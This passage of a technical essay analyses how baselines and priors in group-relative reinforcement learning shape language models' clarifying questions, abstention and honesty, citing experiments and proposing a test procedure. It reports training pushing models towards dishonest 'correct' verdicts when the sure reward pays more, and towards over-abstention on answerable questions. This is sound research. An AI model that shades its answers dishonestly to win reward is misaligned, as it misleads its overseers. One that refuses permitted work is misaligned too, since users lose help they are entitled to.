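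Asking gains slightly only when the failed group contains no questions. If one of the eight failures is a question about seat preference, a pseudo-success gives it the same advantage of −0.111 as the failed bookings, and the group lowers the log-odds of asking by 0.093. This decrease is five times the increase from a group of eight failed bookings.

The expected gradient calculation showed that, averaged over many ambiguous requests, the gain from failed groups nearly cancels the loss from the others.

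### Where the freed probability goes

When training makes a failed response less likely, other responses become more likely, but the cautious one may gain little. Suppose the model books Portland, Oregon in 90% of rollouts, books Portland, Maine in 8%, and asks which one in 2%. A softmax computes these probabilities from one adjustable number per action, called a logit. If training penalises an action by a small amount c, the logit of each other action rises by c times that other action's probability.

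Penalising an Oregon booking moves 86% of the freed probability to the Maine booking and 14% to the question. The question would have received 20% if the two had gained in proportion to their probabilities. Penalising a Maine booking makes the Oregon booking more likely and the question less likely. One penalised Maine booking lowers the question's probability about seven times as much as one penalised Oregon booking raises it.

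On average, the pseudo-success still makes asking more likely, because Oregon bookings are much more common than Maine bookings. But its effect in a single group depends on the group's mix of bookings. Among groups of eight without a question, 51% contain only Oregon bookings, and the pseudo-success makes asking more likely. Another 36% contain one Maine booking, and the two effects almost cancel. The remaining 13% contain two or more Maine bookings, and the pseudo-success makes asking less likely.

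A language model also shares parameters between responses, so penalising one can affect another with similar wording. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applied a single GRPO update to each mathematics question, using groups of eight responses that included both right and wrong ones. For some questions, the right responses became barely more likely or less likely. The effect was strongest when the wrong responses were nearly correct. Removing all negative advantages usually made the probability of the right responses rise more after an update, but full training without them gave scores 1.3% lower on average.

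This matters for caution because good and bad questions often share most of their words. Penalising a bad question like "Which seat would you like?" could also make a good one like "Which Portland do you mean?" less likely. I infer this from the mathematics results of Deng and colleagues, who did not test clarifying questions.

Penalties that vary between failures have a different effect from padding. Feng and colleagues penalise a wrong response by π/(D − π), where π is its probability and D, between 0 and 1, reflects the difficulty of the question. With D = 1, the penalty is 9 for an Oregon booking and 0.09 for a Maine booking. The method then normalises these values within the group, so a rare failure among common ones gets a positive advantage. An equally rare but unhelpful question from the model would also benefit, so the formula favours rare responses in general rather than cautious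 ones.

### Early commitment

Two baselines can give updates with the same average and variance but still lead to different final policies. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Beyond variance reduction* with three actions that always earn 1, 0.7 and 0. The best action started with a probability of only 0.6%, the second-best with 12% and the worst with 88%. They compared a baseline 0.5 above the variance-minimising baseline with one 0.5 below it. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs reached the best action. With the lower baseline and the variance-minimising one, some runs settled permanently on the action worth 0.7.

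A low baseline gives most sampled actions a positive advantage, so training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it happens to try. It may stop sampling the best action before it has tried it enough. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. A high baseline makes the model less likely to repeat what it just did, which slows convergence but keeps other actions available. The average update from a given policy is the same in both cases, but the runs have different policies after the first step.

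The risk grows with the step size. In a simpler problem with two actions worth 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues tested three step sizes with a baseline of −1. The share of runs that ended on the worse action was 5% with the smallest step size, 14% with the middle one and 22% with the largest.

By this reasoning, a pessimistic prior should make a model commit to an action earlier, and an optimistic one should keep a rare cautious action available for longer. The effect is likely to be much smaller in group-relative training, for two reasons. First, with 0/1 rewards, one pseudo-observation moves the baseline of a group of eight by at most 0.111, compared with 0.5 in the experiment. Second, Chung and colleagues used the natural policy gradient, which for a softmax policy divides each step by the probability of the sampled action, so sampling a rare action causes a very large step. For the ordinary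 policy gradient, they prove a more favourable convergence result in the two-action problem.

The effect can be small, as in the ambiguous flight request. On average, the model first asks a question in the seventh group. Over the six failed groups before that, a pseudo-success raises the probability of asking only from 2% to 2.2%, using a step size at which one rewarded question raises it from 2% to 4.3%.

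The nearest evidence from language models comes from tasks that did not reward caution, and it concerns entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. Nan and colleagues found that entropy stayed fairly stable with their virtual success but kept falling under GRPO and PPO. Their model solved 18 of the 30 AIME 2025 mathematics problems (60%) at least once in 256 attempts, against 16 (53%) for GRPO. Their method also changes the clipping limits and includes the virtual reward in the standard deviation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prior mean.

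In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the updates from positive and negative advantages at checkpoints throughout training. In PPO and GRPO, the positive updates moved the model towards the responses it eventually gave, and the negative updates opposed that movement without favouring any stable alternative. They interpret this opposition as a way of sustaining exploration. The result fits the three-action calculation, in which a penalty opposes what the model already does but does not specifically encourage asking.

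### Caution that seldom pays

In the second flight example from the first section, the model asks a question in 40% of rollouts, but the grader rewards only one question in twenty. Bookings succeed 30% of the time. Questions therefore make up about 48% of failures and 10% of successes. On average, the model asks less often both when an optimistic prior penalises failed groups and when a pessimistic prior reinforces successful ones. Asking less is right under this grader, but neither prior teaches the model to ask better questions unless some rewarded ones appear.

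*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies whether a careful response can improve before it disappears. In one example, models judge whether a program is correct. Answering "correct" always earns a reward of b, even if the program has a bug. Answering "buggy" earns r only if the model also supplies an input on which the program fails, so the honest answer is the risky one when the program is buggy. If the model finds such an input with probability p, each group containing both answers pushes the model towards honesty on average when pr > b, and away from it when pr < b.

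The experiment compared a checker that rewards valid evidence with a lottery that pays at random. Both had the same expected reward at the start and used centred advantages in groups of eight. On a logic task with pr/b = 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in the four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. It collapsed in all four runs with the lottery. Honesty recovered with the checker because the model got better at producing evidence, which eventually made honesty the better choice, whereas the lottery did not reward that improvement.

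A prior could help only by slowing the early decline. One pseudo-success would instead speed up the decline by about 2%, because it raises the average update in groups of eight from 7/8 to 8/9 of the true gradient.

Changing the reward worked better. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model by rewarding only valid evidence, then switched to a payoff at which the original model became mostly dishonest. With this first stage, the model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. Without it, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

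### Rewards between right and wrong

Many recipes for training models to abstain give a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. A pseudo-observation can take any of these three values, and its value determines the advantage when every response in a group abstains. The table gives centred advantages in groups of eight with one pseudo-observation.

| Group of eight | Response | No padding | Value +1 | Value 0 | Value −1 |
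|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All abstain | Each abstention | 0 | −0.111 | 0 | +0.111 |
| All wrong | Each answer | 0 | −0.222 | −0.111 | 0 |
| All right | Each answer | 0 | 0 | +0.111 | +0.222 |
| Seven wrong, one abstains | The abstention | +0.875 | +0.667 | +0.778 | +0.889 |
| Seven right, one abstains | The abstention | −0.875 | −0.889 | −0.778 | −0.667 |

When every response in a group abstains, a pseudo-observation of +1 discourages abstention and one of −1 reinforces it, whether or not the model could have answered. A value of 0, the reward for abstaining, does neither, but it still suppresses wrong answers in groups that are all wrong and reinforces right answers in groups that are all right. It is therefore the most neutral choice for unanimous groups, though it also reduces the advantage of a lone abstention among wrong answers.

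Dividing by the padded standard deviation removes the useful distinction between a group of all abstentions and a group of all wrong answers. With a virtual reward of +1 and eight responses per group, every response gets an advantage of −0.354 in both cases.

When the model almost always abstains on a question it cannot answer, the average update still favours abstention, because a rare wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.12. But padding narrows the gap between the advantages of abstaining and answering from 2.65 to 1.77, which weakens the push towards abstention by a third.

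### A baseline with a floor

*CoRPO* prevents the baseline from falling below a threshold that marks a correct response:

b = max(threshold, group mean)

The method is designed for graded rewards, under which a bad response can get a positive advantage because the others in its group are worse. In one early batch of ordinary training, 18% of rollouts were failures with positive advantages. The floor eliminates these cases. It acts like an optimistic prior in poor groups and has no effect in good ones, so no single pseudocount describes it.

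The floor often stops training from reinforcing abstentions. Suppose right answers earn +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1, with a floor of 0. If the model rarely abstains and its answers are right 30% of the time, abstaining is better than answering. In groups of eight without a floor, an abstention gets an average advantage of +0.35 and an answer gets 0. With the floor, the averages are −0.02 and −0.42. The gap widens slightly from 0.35 to 0.39, so the average update still favours abstention, but abstentions never receive a positive advantage.

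The position of the floor matters too. Suppose an abstention earns a reward of 0.3, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, and the designer sets the floor at 0.5. On a prompt where every answer is wrong and the model abstains 2% of the time, a group of eight without an abstention raises the log-odds of abstaining by 0.08, while a group with one abstention lowers them by 0.126. The average change is still positive, but training encourages abstention only in groups that contain no abstentions.

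The published tests do not settle whether this matters in practice. *CoRPO* trains a model to rate two candidate solutions, and the rating scale has no option for "don't know". With groups of eight, the floor slowed early progress on hard coding problems. Halfway through training, the model with the floor solved 75.6% of them at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 87.0% for GRPO. By the end, the scores were 80.9% and 81.7%. On hard mathematics problems, which were not in the training data, the model with the floor scored 81.2%, compared with 78.8% for GRPO.

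### Separate baselines for cautious responses

A designer who wants to protect caution might give cautious responses their own baseline. *Stratified GRPO* (2025) takes a similar approach with search agents. It groups rollouts into strata, for example by the number of searches, and calculates advantages within each stratum. It reports average gains of up to 11.3 points over GRPO on seven question-answering benchmarks, and attributes them to removing the bias from comparing very different kinds of rollout.

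For caution, that comparison is what training has to learn from. Let P be the probability of a cautious response, and let q_c and q_b be the success rates of cautious and bold responses. The expected reward is P·q_c + (1 − P)·q_b, and its gradient is

∇J = (q_c − q_b)·∇P + P·∇q_c + (1 − P)·∇q_b

The first term changes how often the model is cautious, and the others improve each kind of response. If cautious responses have a fixed baseline b_c and bold ones have b_b, the baselines subtract (b_c − b_b)·∇P from the expected gradient. The usual proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged does not apply, because the baseline depends on the response. If each baseline equals the success rate of its own kind of response, the subtraction cancels the first term.

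In the example where questions always succeed and bookings succeed 30% of the time, every question would get an advantage of 1 − 1 = 0, and bookings would get an average advantage of 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. Training could improve the bookings, but the expected update would not directly make asking more likely, even though asking is far better.

Small groups make this worse. Suppose the model asks a question in 2% of rollouts and each stratum uses its own sample mean as the baseline. If only one rollout in a group asks, its reward equals the stratum mean, so its advantage is zero. Only about 1% of groups of eight contain two or more rollouts that ask, so training would almost never provide a signal about asking.

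Giving cautious responses their own prior weakens the comparison without removing it. With two pseudo-observations in a group of eight, the coefficient of ∇P becomes

0.9·(q_c − q_b) − 0.2·(m_c − m_b)

where m_c and m_b are the prior means for cautious and bold responses. With a common prior, the coefficient in the example is 0.63. If the prior means equal the true success rates of 1 and 0.3, it falls to 0.49. A high prior for caution therefore makes caution less likely, because it raises the baseline that cautious responses have to beat.

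A low prior has the opposite effect. With m_c = 0 and m_b = 0.3, the coefficient rises to 0.69, but the extra 0.06 does not depend on whether asking was useful. On average, adding a small reward bonus for every question would have almost the same effect, and it would also encourage needless questions.

### Experiments that train abstention

The experiments below show how rewards, advantage estimators and shared parameters affect abstention. They do not measure the effect of a prior, because none varies the pseudocount or prior mean while keeping the reward fixed.

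*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on factual questions with retrieved documents, and varied the reward for abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) kept that reward at 0 and varied the penalty for wrong answers, using centred advantages without division. Its mathematics runs used Qwen3.5-4B.

| Experiment | Reward for right / abstain / wrong | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
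|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | +1 / −1 / −1 | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Wei and colleagues | +1 / −0.5 / −1 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| Wei and colleagues | +1 / 0 / −1 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| Wei and colleagues | +1 / +0.5 / −1 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | +1 / 0 / 0 | 88.6% | about 0% | 11.4% |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | +1 / 0 / −10 | about 63% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

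Abstention almost disappeared when it earned no more than a wrong answer. Raising its reward from −0.5 to 0 increased abstention by 8.6 percentage points, mostly in place of wrong answers, and reduced right answers by only 1.1 points. Raising the reward further to +0.5 increased abstention by another 9.7 points, of which 6.1 replaced right answers.

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles. With a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80. By step 300 this had fallen to 10%, while abstention on hard puzzles stayed above 95%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. Under that penalty, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is more than 95% likely to be right.

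Bottman and Oblomkov found a similar collapse on school mathematics problems, using groups of eight and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that started at 70% accuracy. In both runs with a penalty of about 9 for wrong answers, the model ended up answering at most 3% of problems. It kept answering when the penalty was about 3.

A collapse can spread from hard questions to easy ones because all questions share the model's parameters. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin each response by choosing whether to answer or refuse. They used the unbiased leave-one-out estimator and a mixture of questions on which always answering lost points. On 500 questions that the model could answer, its median probability of choosing to answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced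 to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When the hard questions contributed no reward signal, the median stayed at 1.000.

The collapse is also hard to reverse through training. If the model answers with probability a, the score of a refusal with respect to the log-odds of answering is −a, so any refusal's effect on the update approaches zero as a does. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty for moving away from the original model, which many recipes include to keep training stable, shrinks by the same factor. In their run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps before it recovered.

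An optimistic prior would do little to speed up that recovery. Ordinary training gets no signal from a group of eight refusals. A pseudo-observation of +1 gives each refusal an advantage of −0.111, but at a = 0.0001, the eight together raise the log-odds of answering by only 0.00009.

Che and colleagues propose removing refusal as an action during training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and the system withholds answers below a confidence threshold only after deployment. In their runs at 1.5 billion parameters, the share of questions answered once the threshold was applied rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

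Dividing by the group's standard deviation can cause the opposite error, as it did with the threefold penalty for wrong answers. Che and colleagues find the same effect when answers are rare, because a lone answer's advantage then depends only on whether it is right. With a penalty of 4.5, the model should answer only when its accuracy is above 82%, but training encourages answering above 50%.

### Over-abstention

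If an experiment counts only wrong answers, a model that always refuses gets a perfect score. This problem predates GRPO. *Learning When Not to Answer* (2019) found that a system rewarded equally for a correct answer and for "no answer" learned to give "no answer" every time, so the paper used a higher reward for correct answers.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses different rewards for answerable and unanswerable questions. "I don't know" earns −1 on an answerable question, compared with 0 for a wrong answer. On an unanswerable question it earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also identifies the missing information. This penalises needless refusals directly, which no prior on a group's average reward can do. However, the designer has to know in advance which questions are answerable.

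Rewarding the careful verdict too generously can also cause errors elsewhere. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised the expected reward for finding a bug to three times the sure reward for "correct", two coding models began to report bugs in correct programs. After 100 training steps, the share of correct programs they recognised had fallen from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other.

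The overall abstention rate also does not show whether a model abstains on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science that included an option to abstain. When the right answer was available, abstention ranged from 0% to 63%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one should have made every model abstain, but it raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra, which abstained most often, went from 63% to 74%, so most of its abstentions did not depend on whether a right answer was available.

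## Judging the training results

The abstention experiments did not vary the prior on its own, so the direct evidence about priors comes from training on mathematics, logic puzzles and optimisation problems. The published results range from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of 17. A simple calculation shows how much of these changes a better baseline could plausibly explain.

### A ceiling on variance reduction

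Suppose the squared length of a response's score is unrelated to its reward. The variance from each rollout's term in the gradient is then proportional to the average squared advantage. As shown earlier, the average squared advantage is p(1 − p) · G/(G − 1) with the leave-one-out mean as the baseline and p(1 − p) with the true success rate p. The difference is the leave-one-out mean's squared error, p(1 − p)/(G − 1). Replacing the leave-one-out mean with the true success rate therefore removes 1/G of this variance, which is 50% for two rollouts, 25% for four and 12.5% for eight.

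Once we average over the group, the variance is proportional to 1/(G − 1) with the leave-one-out mean and to 1/G with the true success rate p. Knowing p exactly therefore reduces the variance as much as adding one rollout per prompt.

A real prior improves only the estimate of p. If it removes a fraction f of the leave-one-out mean's squared error, it reduces the variance by a fraction f/G. With the best linear weight, f is κ/(G − 1 + κ). For the success rates that Koyluoglu fitted to Qwen3-4B, where κ is 0.63, the variance would fall by 19% with two rollouts, 4% with four and 1% with eight.

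This calculation leaves out the products of terms from different rollouts. They matter only if a prompt's true gradient is large compared with the noise from one rollout, as it is in the one-parameter model at p = 0.5, where the right baseline removed all the noise. But in a language model with billions of parameters, most of a response's score probably has little to do with whether the answer is right. The calculation also leaves out the noise from drawing prompts, which no baseline changes. Including it would make the percentage reductions smaller.

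The assumption about score lengths can fail in either direction. At p = 0.2, if wrong responses have twice the squared score length of right ones, the ceiling rises to 33% for four rollouts and 18% for eight. If right responses have twice the squared score length of wrong ones, it falls to 18% and 9%. Yu and colleagues show that the variance-minimising baseline reduces to the mean reward when score lengths vary little between samples, which they expect when the policy is nearly deterministic. But when such a policy chooses between discrete answers, score lengths can vary widely, as in the one-parameter model at p = 0.9.

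### Measurements of gradient variance

Zeng and colleagues report that their shrinkage baseline reduced gradient variance by 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% in four training comparisons. They used between two and eight rollouts per prompt. The 67.1% reduction is above the ceiling for every group size they tried, and the 31.6% reduction is above it for groups of four or more.

These figures compare separate training runs, whose policies diverge. If one run has raised a prompt's success rate to 0.8 while the other is still at 0.5, the first run's reward variance on that prompt is 0.16 instead of 0.25, which is 36% lower even if both runs use the same baseline.

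Zeng and colleagues also made the comparison on one fixed model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They sampled 256 responses to each of 128 mathematics problems and computed a reference gradient from all of them. They then drew twenty small batches of 64 problems and measured the squared distance between each batch's gradient and the reference. In a separate test on checkpoints from training, they measured how far each baseline was from the true success rate, which they estimated from 128 responses per problem. The table shows the results of both tests.

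| Rollouts per prompt | Ceiling | Baseline error removed | Variance reduction implied by that error | Measured variance reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 39.4% | 19.7% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 25.1% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 13.4% | 1.7% | 5.7% |

All three measured reductions are below the ceiling. They do not follow the implied values closely, perhaps because the two tests used different checkpoints and twenty batches leave some noise.

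A second test, on a fixed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model with four rollouts, agrees better with the prediction. With a shrinkage weight of 0.4, the gradient variance fell by 14.7% on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars and by 11.8% on an arithmetic game. The weights that Zeng and colleagues' method estimated on these tasks, after correction for the sampling noise the method leaves in, imply a between-prompt variance of about 0.3 times the leave-one-out mean's noise variance. By the error formula, a weight of 0.4 then leaves 0.6² + 0.4² × 0.3, or about 41%, of the squared error. Removing the other 59% should cut the gradient variance by 0.59/4, or about 15%. When Zeng and colleagues mixed the two tasks in equal parts, the reduction was only 5.3%, although the success rates were similar. One possible reason is that the two tasks produce gradients that point in different directions, so more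 of the variance depends on which prompts are in the batch.

### Accuracy with shrinkage baselines

The next table lists the main comparison from each study. The scores are percentages, with the score using the prior first and the score for the closest comparison without it second.

| Study | Model and training data | Rollouts | Checkpoint | With prior / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, GSM8K | 2 | Last, mean of five seeds | 55.22 / 54.49 |
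| | | 4 | | 57.33 / 56.34 |
| | | 8 | | 58.93 / 58.31 |
| *EBPO* | Qwen3-8B, DAPO-Math-17K | 4 | Best on validation data | 64.39 / 58.72 |
| | | 8 | | 65.54 / 54.26 |
| | | 16 | | 64.64 / 63.16 |
| | | 32 | | 62.41 / 62.91 |
| Nan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 8 in their examples | After 20 epochs | 10.90 / 9.99 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, OpenR1 | 16 | Best on validation data | 32.2 / 31.8 |
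| *SLAI T-Rex-V2* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, operations research | 8 | Last, one run | 44.35 / 48.02 |

The GSM8K experiment is the most careful of these. Zeng and colleagues trained for 500 steps with 64 questions per step and five random seeds for each setting. They compared their method with five baselines, and a different one came second at each group size. REINFORCE++ (54.82), which subtracts the average reward of the whole batch, was second with two rollouts. ReMax (56.47), which subtracts the reward of the model's greedy response, was second with four, and the leave-one-out mean (58.31) was second with eight. The leave-one-out mean is the right comparison at every size because it is their method without the shrinkage.

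Shrinkage improved on that baseline by 0.7, 1.0 and 0.6 points. The standard errors, calculated from the scores of individual seeds, are about 0.35, 0.44 and 0.44, so no single gain is conclusive. The average gain is 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.24, which is good evidence of a small improvement on this task.

Shrinkage raised accuracy by 1.0 point, more than variance reduction would suggest. With leave-one-out baselines, going from four rollouts to eight raised accuracy by 2.0 points and should have cut the variance by 57%. If accuracy rises in proportion to the fall in log variance, a perfect baseline at four rollouts would add about 0.7 points, and the 8.6% reduction measured on Qwen3-4B-Base would add about 0.2. Given the standard error, chance could explain the difference, but shrinkage may also help in some way other than reducing variance.

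Some of the other gains are much harder to attribute to variance. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the truth-teller puzzles with eight rollouts, accuracy on four-person puzzles was 75.9% with shrinkage and 58.4% without it. A perfect baseline would help only as much as a ninth rollout, which is unlikely to add 17 points. On harder puzzles in the same experiment, the gains were 2.5 to 8.6 points. The paper gives per-seed results only for GSM8K, so some of these differences may come from one run going unusually well or badly.

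There is less evidence from training with graded rewards. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on scores from a model of human preferences. Its win rate rose from 55.3% to 56.7% on one chat benchmark, from 5.6% to 7.4% on a harder version, and from 20.2% to 23.4% on creative writing. All three win rates rose, but they come from the same pair of trained models.

*EBPO*'s largest lead over GRPO is 11.28 points, with eight rollouts. Much of that lead comes from an unusually poor result for GRPO, which scored 58.72 with four rollouts, 54.26 with eight and 63.16 with sixteen, although more rollouts should not make it worse. If its score with eight had fallen between the other two, the lead would have been between 2.4 and 6.8 points. The evaluation ran each benchmark 32 times, which reduces noise from sampling answers but not the differences between training runs.

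The comparison also changes more than the baseline. *EBPO* divides advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch, while GRPO divides by that of each group, and no run used the batch-wide divisor without the prior. The main results also come from training on one mathematical topic after another. With four rollouts and shuffled training data, EBPO averaged 60.0 over the five benchmarks for Qwen3-8B and 59.9 for Qwen3-14B, while GRPO trained on topic-ordered data averaged 58.7 and 59.9. This comparison is imperfect because the data orders differ, but it suggests that most of EBPO's lead depends on topic order. As noted earlier, EBPO's running average adapts too slowly for the paper's explanation of that effect to hold.

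### Accuracy with imaginary rewards

Nan and colleagues both changed the clipping limits and added a virtual success, but they also tested each change separately. They summarize performance with the area under the pass@k curve for k from 1 to 256, where pass@k is the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts.

| Setting | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.33 | 81.04 |
| New clipping limits only | 28.48 | 81.22 |
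| Virtual success only | 29.56 | 83.85 |
| Both | 30.54 | 84.37 |
| Both, keeping groups that failed completely | 31.28 | 86.09 |
| Same, with a medium virtual reward | 30.39 | 84.98 |
| Same, with the minimum virtual reward | 29.06 | 84.29 |
| Same, with two virtual successes | 30.96 | 84.79 |
| Same, with four virtual successes | 28.85 | 84.21 |

Three quarters of the improvement on AIME, and two thirds on AMC, appeared while training still discarded groups that fail completely. In that setting the virtual success can act only on mixed groups, although the usual argument for it is that it extracts a signal from the groups that fail completely.

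The last four rows come closest in these studies to testing the prior alone, because they change only its mean or its pseudocount. One virtual success did best, and the score fell with a lower virtual reward or with more virtual successes. The settings rank in the same order on both benchmarks, but both were run on the same trained models, so they are not independent checks on luck in training. The benchmarks are also small, with 30 and 40 problems. The headline gain in pass@1 on AIME, from 9.99% to 10.90%, is about a quarter of a problem.

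Zhang and colleagues tested their prior alone by adding it to ordinary GRPO in unanimous groups. Average accuracy rose from 0.318 to 0.322, and the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 0.580 to 0.594. In their main comparison, which used the same model and benchmarks, a gap of 0.005 in average accuracy had a p-value of 0.28, so the 0.004 gain from adding the prior is probably within the noise. The version with the prior also used 6% less compute, which suggests that it kept only some of the rollouts in unanimous groups, as the full method does. The full method roughly halves total compute per step by choosing which rollouts to generate and keep, so that saving is not evidence of the prior's effect.

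The prior also made gradient norms about 1.5 times larger at the three training steps that Zhang and colleagues list. They take this as a sign of more effective training, and *EBPO* interprets its own larger gradients the same way. But the average squared norm of a gradient estimate is the squared norm of the true gradient plus the variance, so added noise also increases it.

When advantages are not divided by a standard deviation, padding unanimous groups of eight with one success and one failure raises the expected gradient by 10% for a prompt with p = 0.02. It also raises the average squared advantage by about half, from 0.017 to 0.026. If the lengths of the score vectors are unrelated to reward, the variance also rises by about half, so the estimate's signal-to-noise ratio falls.

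*SLAI T-Rex-V2* reports a comparison that keeps more of the training set-up fixed. Four runs started from the same DeepSeek-V4-Flash weights and used the same prompts, rewards, learning rate and clipping for 200 updates, each with 32 prompts and about eight responses per prompt. One run replaced the group mean with a constant baseline of 0.1 whenever no response was correct. It finished at 44.35% on the validation problems, while ordinary group-mean training finished at 48.02%. Their best checkpoints scored 47.18% and 50.00%, respectively.

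The final gap is 13 of the 354 validation records, which were made from 177 problems in two formats. Before any training, the four runs had identical weights but scored between 33.90% and 40.11%, a range of 22 records. The report attributes this spread to small numerical differences that can change which parts of the network process a token. With one run per variant, the final gap is weak evidence that the constant baseline hurts accuracy and somewhat better evidence against a large benefit.

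The constant baseline seemed to help early on. Between updates 41 and 100, the average training reward was 0.739, compared with 0.703 for the ordinary run. Later, the two models differed much more in behaviour than in accuracy. Over the last ten updates, responses averaged 6,247 tokens with the constant baseline and 2,729 without it, and entropy was three times as high with the constant baseline.

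### Why penalised failures can become longer

The length increase has a plausible mathematical cause. Many GRPO implementations divide each response's loss by its length. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* points out that this weakens the penalty per token on long responses. A failed response with an advantage of −0.1 contributes −0.0001 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.00002 if it has 5,000.

The division also breaks the proof that a constant baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The average score is zero, but the average of the score divided by length is

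E[(1/L) · ∇ log π] = Σ (1/L) · ∇π = ∇E[1/L]

Subtracting a constant c from every reward therefore adds −c · ∇E[1/L] to the expected update, which pushes the model towards longer responses. If the constant applies only when all G responses fail, the extra term is

−c · (1 − p)^(G−1) · ∇E[failure/L]

where "failure" is 1 for a wrong response and 0 for a right one. The model can lower this average by failing less often or by making its failures longer. On a prompt that it cannot solve, only the second is possible.

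Without the division by length, the extra term becomes c · (1 − p)^(G−1) · ∇p. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* derives the equivalent result for the sum over a group, which is c times the gradient of the chance of at least one success in G attempts. The constant baseline would then slightly favour hard prompts and would not, on average, push responses to be longer.

A small number of groups may have been enough to cause the change. In another of the four runs, 453 of the 6,400 sampled groups, or 7%, failed completely. Both Nan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also divide by length in their training objectives. Nan and colleagues found that evaluation responses first got shorter and then stabilised in length with their method, while they kept getting shorter under GRPO. This fits the calculation but could have other causes, since their method also changes the clipping.

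Differences between failures may provide a better signal. The main training recipe in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* keeps the ordinary group mean and has the grader score failures by severity. On the 93 hardest test problems, replacing 0/1 rewards with graded scores raised accuracy from 25.5% to 34.4%. Excluding responses that the grader could not judge fairly, such as those that ran out of time, raised it further to 35.9%. When every response in a group fails, graded scores can still give some responses positive advantages and others negative ones, so training can favour a program that runs but returns the wrong number over one with a syntax error.

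### A procedure for testing a new prior

The first step, which needs no training, is to compute the advantage of a success and of a failure under the new rule for every number of successes from 0 to G, and then the prompt weight W(p) over the range of success rates in the data. If the weight is higher than before on all prompts, a change in the learning rate could have the same effect as the prior. If it varies with p, the method changes which prompts training favours, and a fair comparison should include a run that applies the same weights without a prior. With three or more reward values, W(p) is not enough, so the calculation should give the average advantage of each kind of action, as in the examples with a penalty for wrong answers. A loss that does not divide by response length is simplest to use.

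The next step is to measure the variance on one fixed checkpoint. The design that Zeng and colleagues used for Qwen3-4B-Base works well. It involves computing a reference gradient from a large pool of responses, drawing many small batches from the pool, and applying both baselines to the same batches. Rescaling the two gradients to the same average size before comparing their variances is necessary because, in groups of eight, the plain centred gradient has 23% less variance than the leave-one-out gradient only because it is an eighth smaller. If the variance reduction after rescaling is well above 1/G, either score lengths are related to rewards or the comparison has changed something besides the baseline.

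Training runs should differ only in the prior, with the same divisor, clipping limits, data order and rule for discarding groups. A useful control compares a run that adds one pseudo-success to every group with a run that adds one pseudo-failure. With centred advantages and no division by standard deviation or length, both priors multiply the expected gradient by 8/9 in groups of eight. Any consistent difference in results must therefore come from noise in the updates, clipping or the different paths that the policies take, and not from a difference in the average update from a given policy.

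The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the effect that matters. In the GSM8K experiment, final scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.65 points. With that much variation, five seeds per method are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 1.1 points, but detecting a half-point difference takes about 26. The rule for choosing a checkpoint should be fixed in advance and be the same for every method. Scoring the starting model several times takes little compute and would reveal evaluation noise like the 22-record range in *SLAI T-Rex-V2*.

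None of these training studies measured cautious actions, so testing for an effect on them requires new prompts. Some should be ambiguous, such as a request for a flight to "Portland", and others clear, such as a request for a flight to "Portland, Oregon". The test should record how often the model asks for clarification on each kind. If a fifth of the prompts are ambiguous, a model that asks on 40% of the ambiguous prompts and 5% of the clear ones has the same overall rate, 12%, as a model that asks on 12% of both.

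The log should also count useful and useless questions separately and record how often a group contains no question, to show whether the model seldom asks or asks badly. All these rates should come from sampled responses. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* used greedy decoding for validation, which would almost never produce a question with a probability of 2% and so would not reveal a rise from 2% to 4%. With 2,000 sampled responses of each kind, the standard error at 2% is about 0.3 percentage points, and somewhat larger if many responses share the same prompt.
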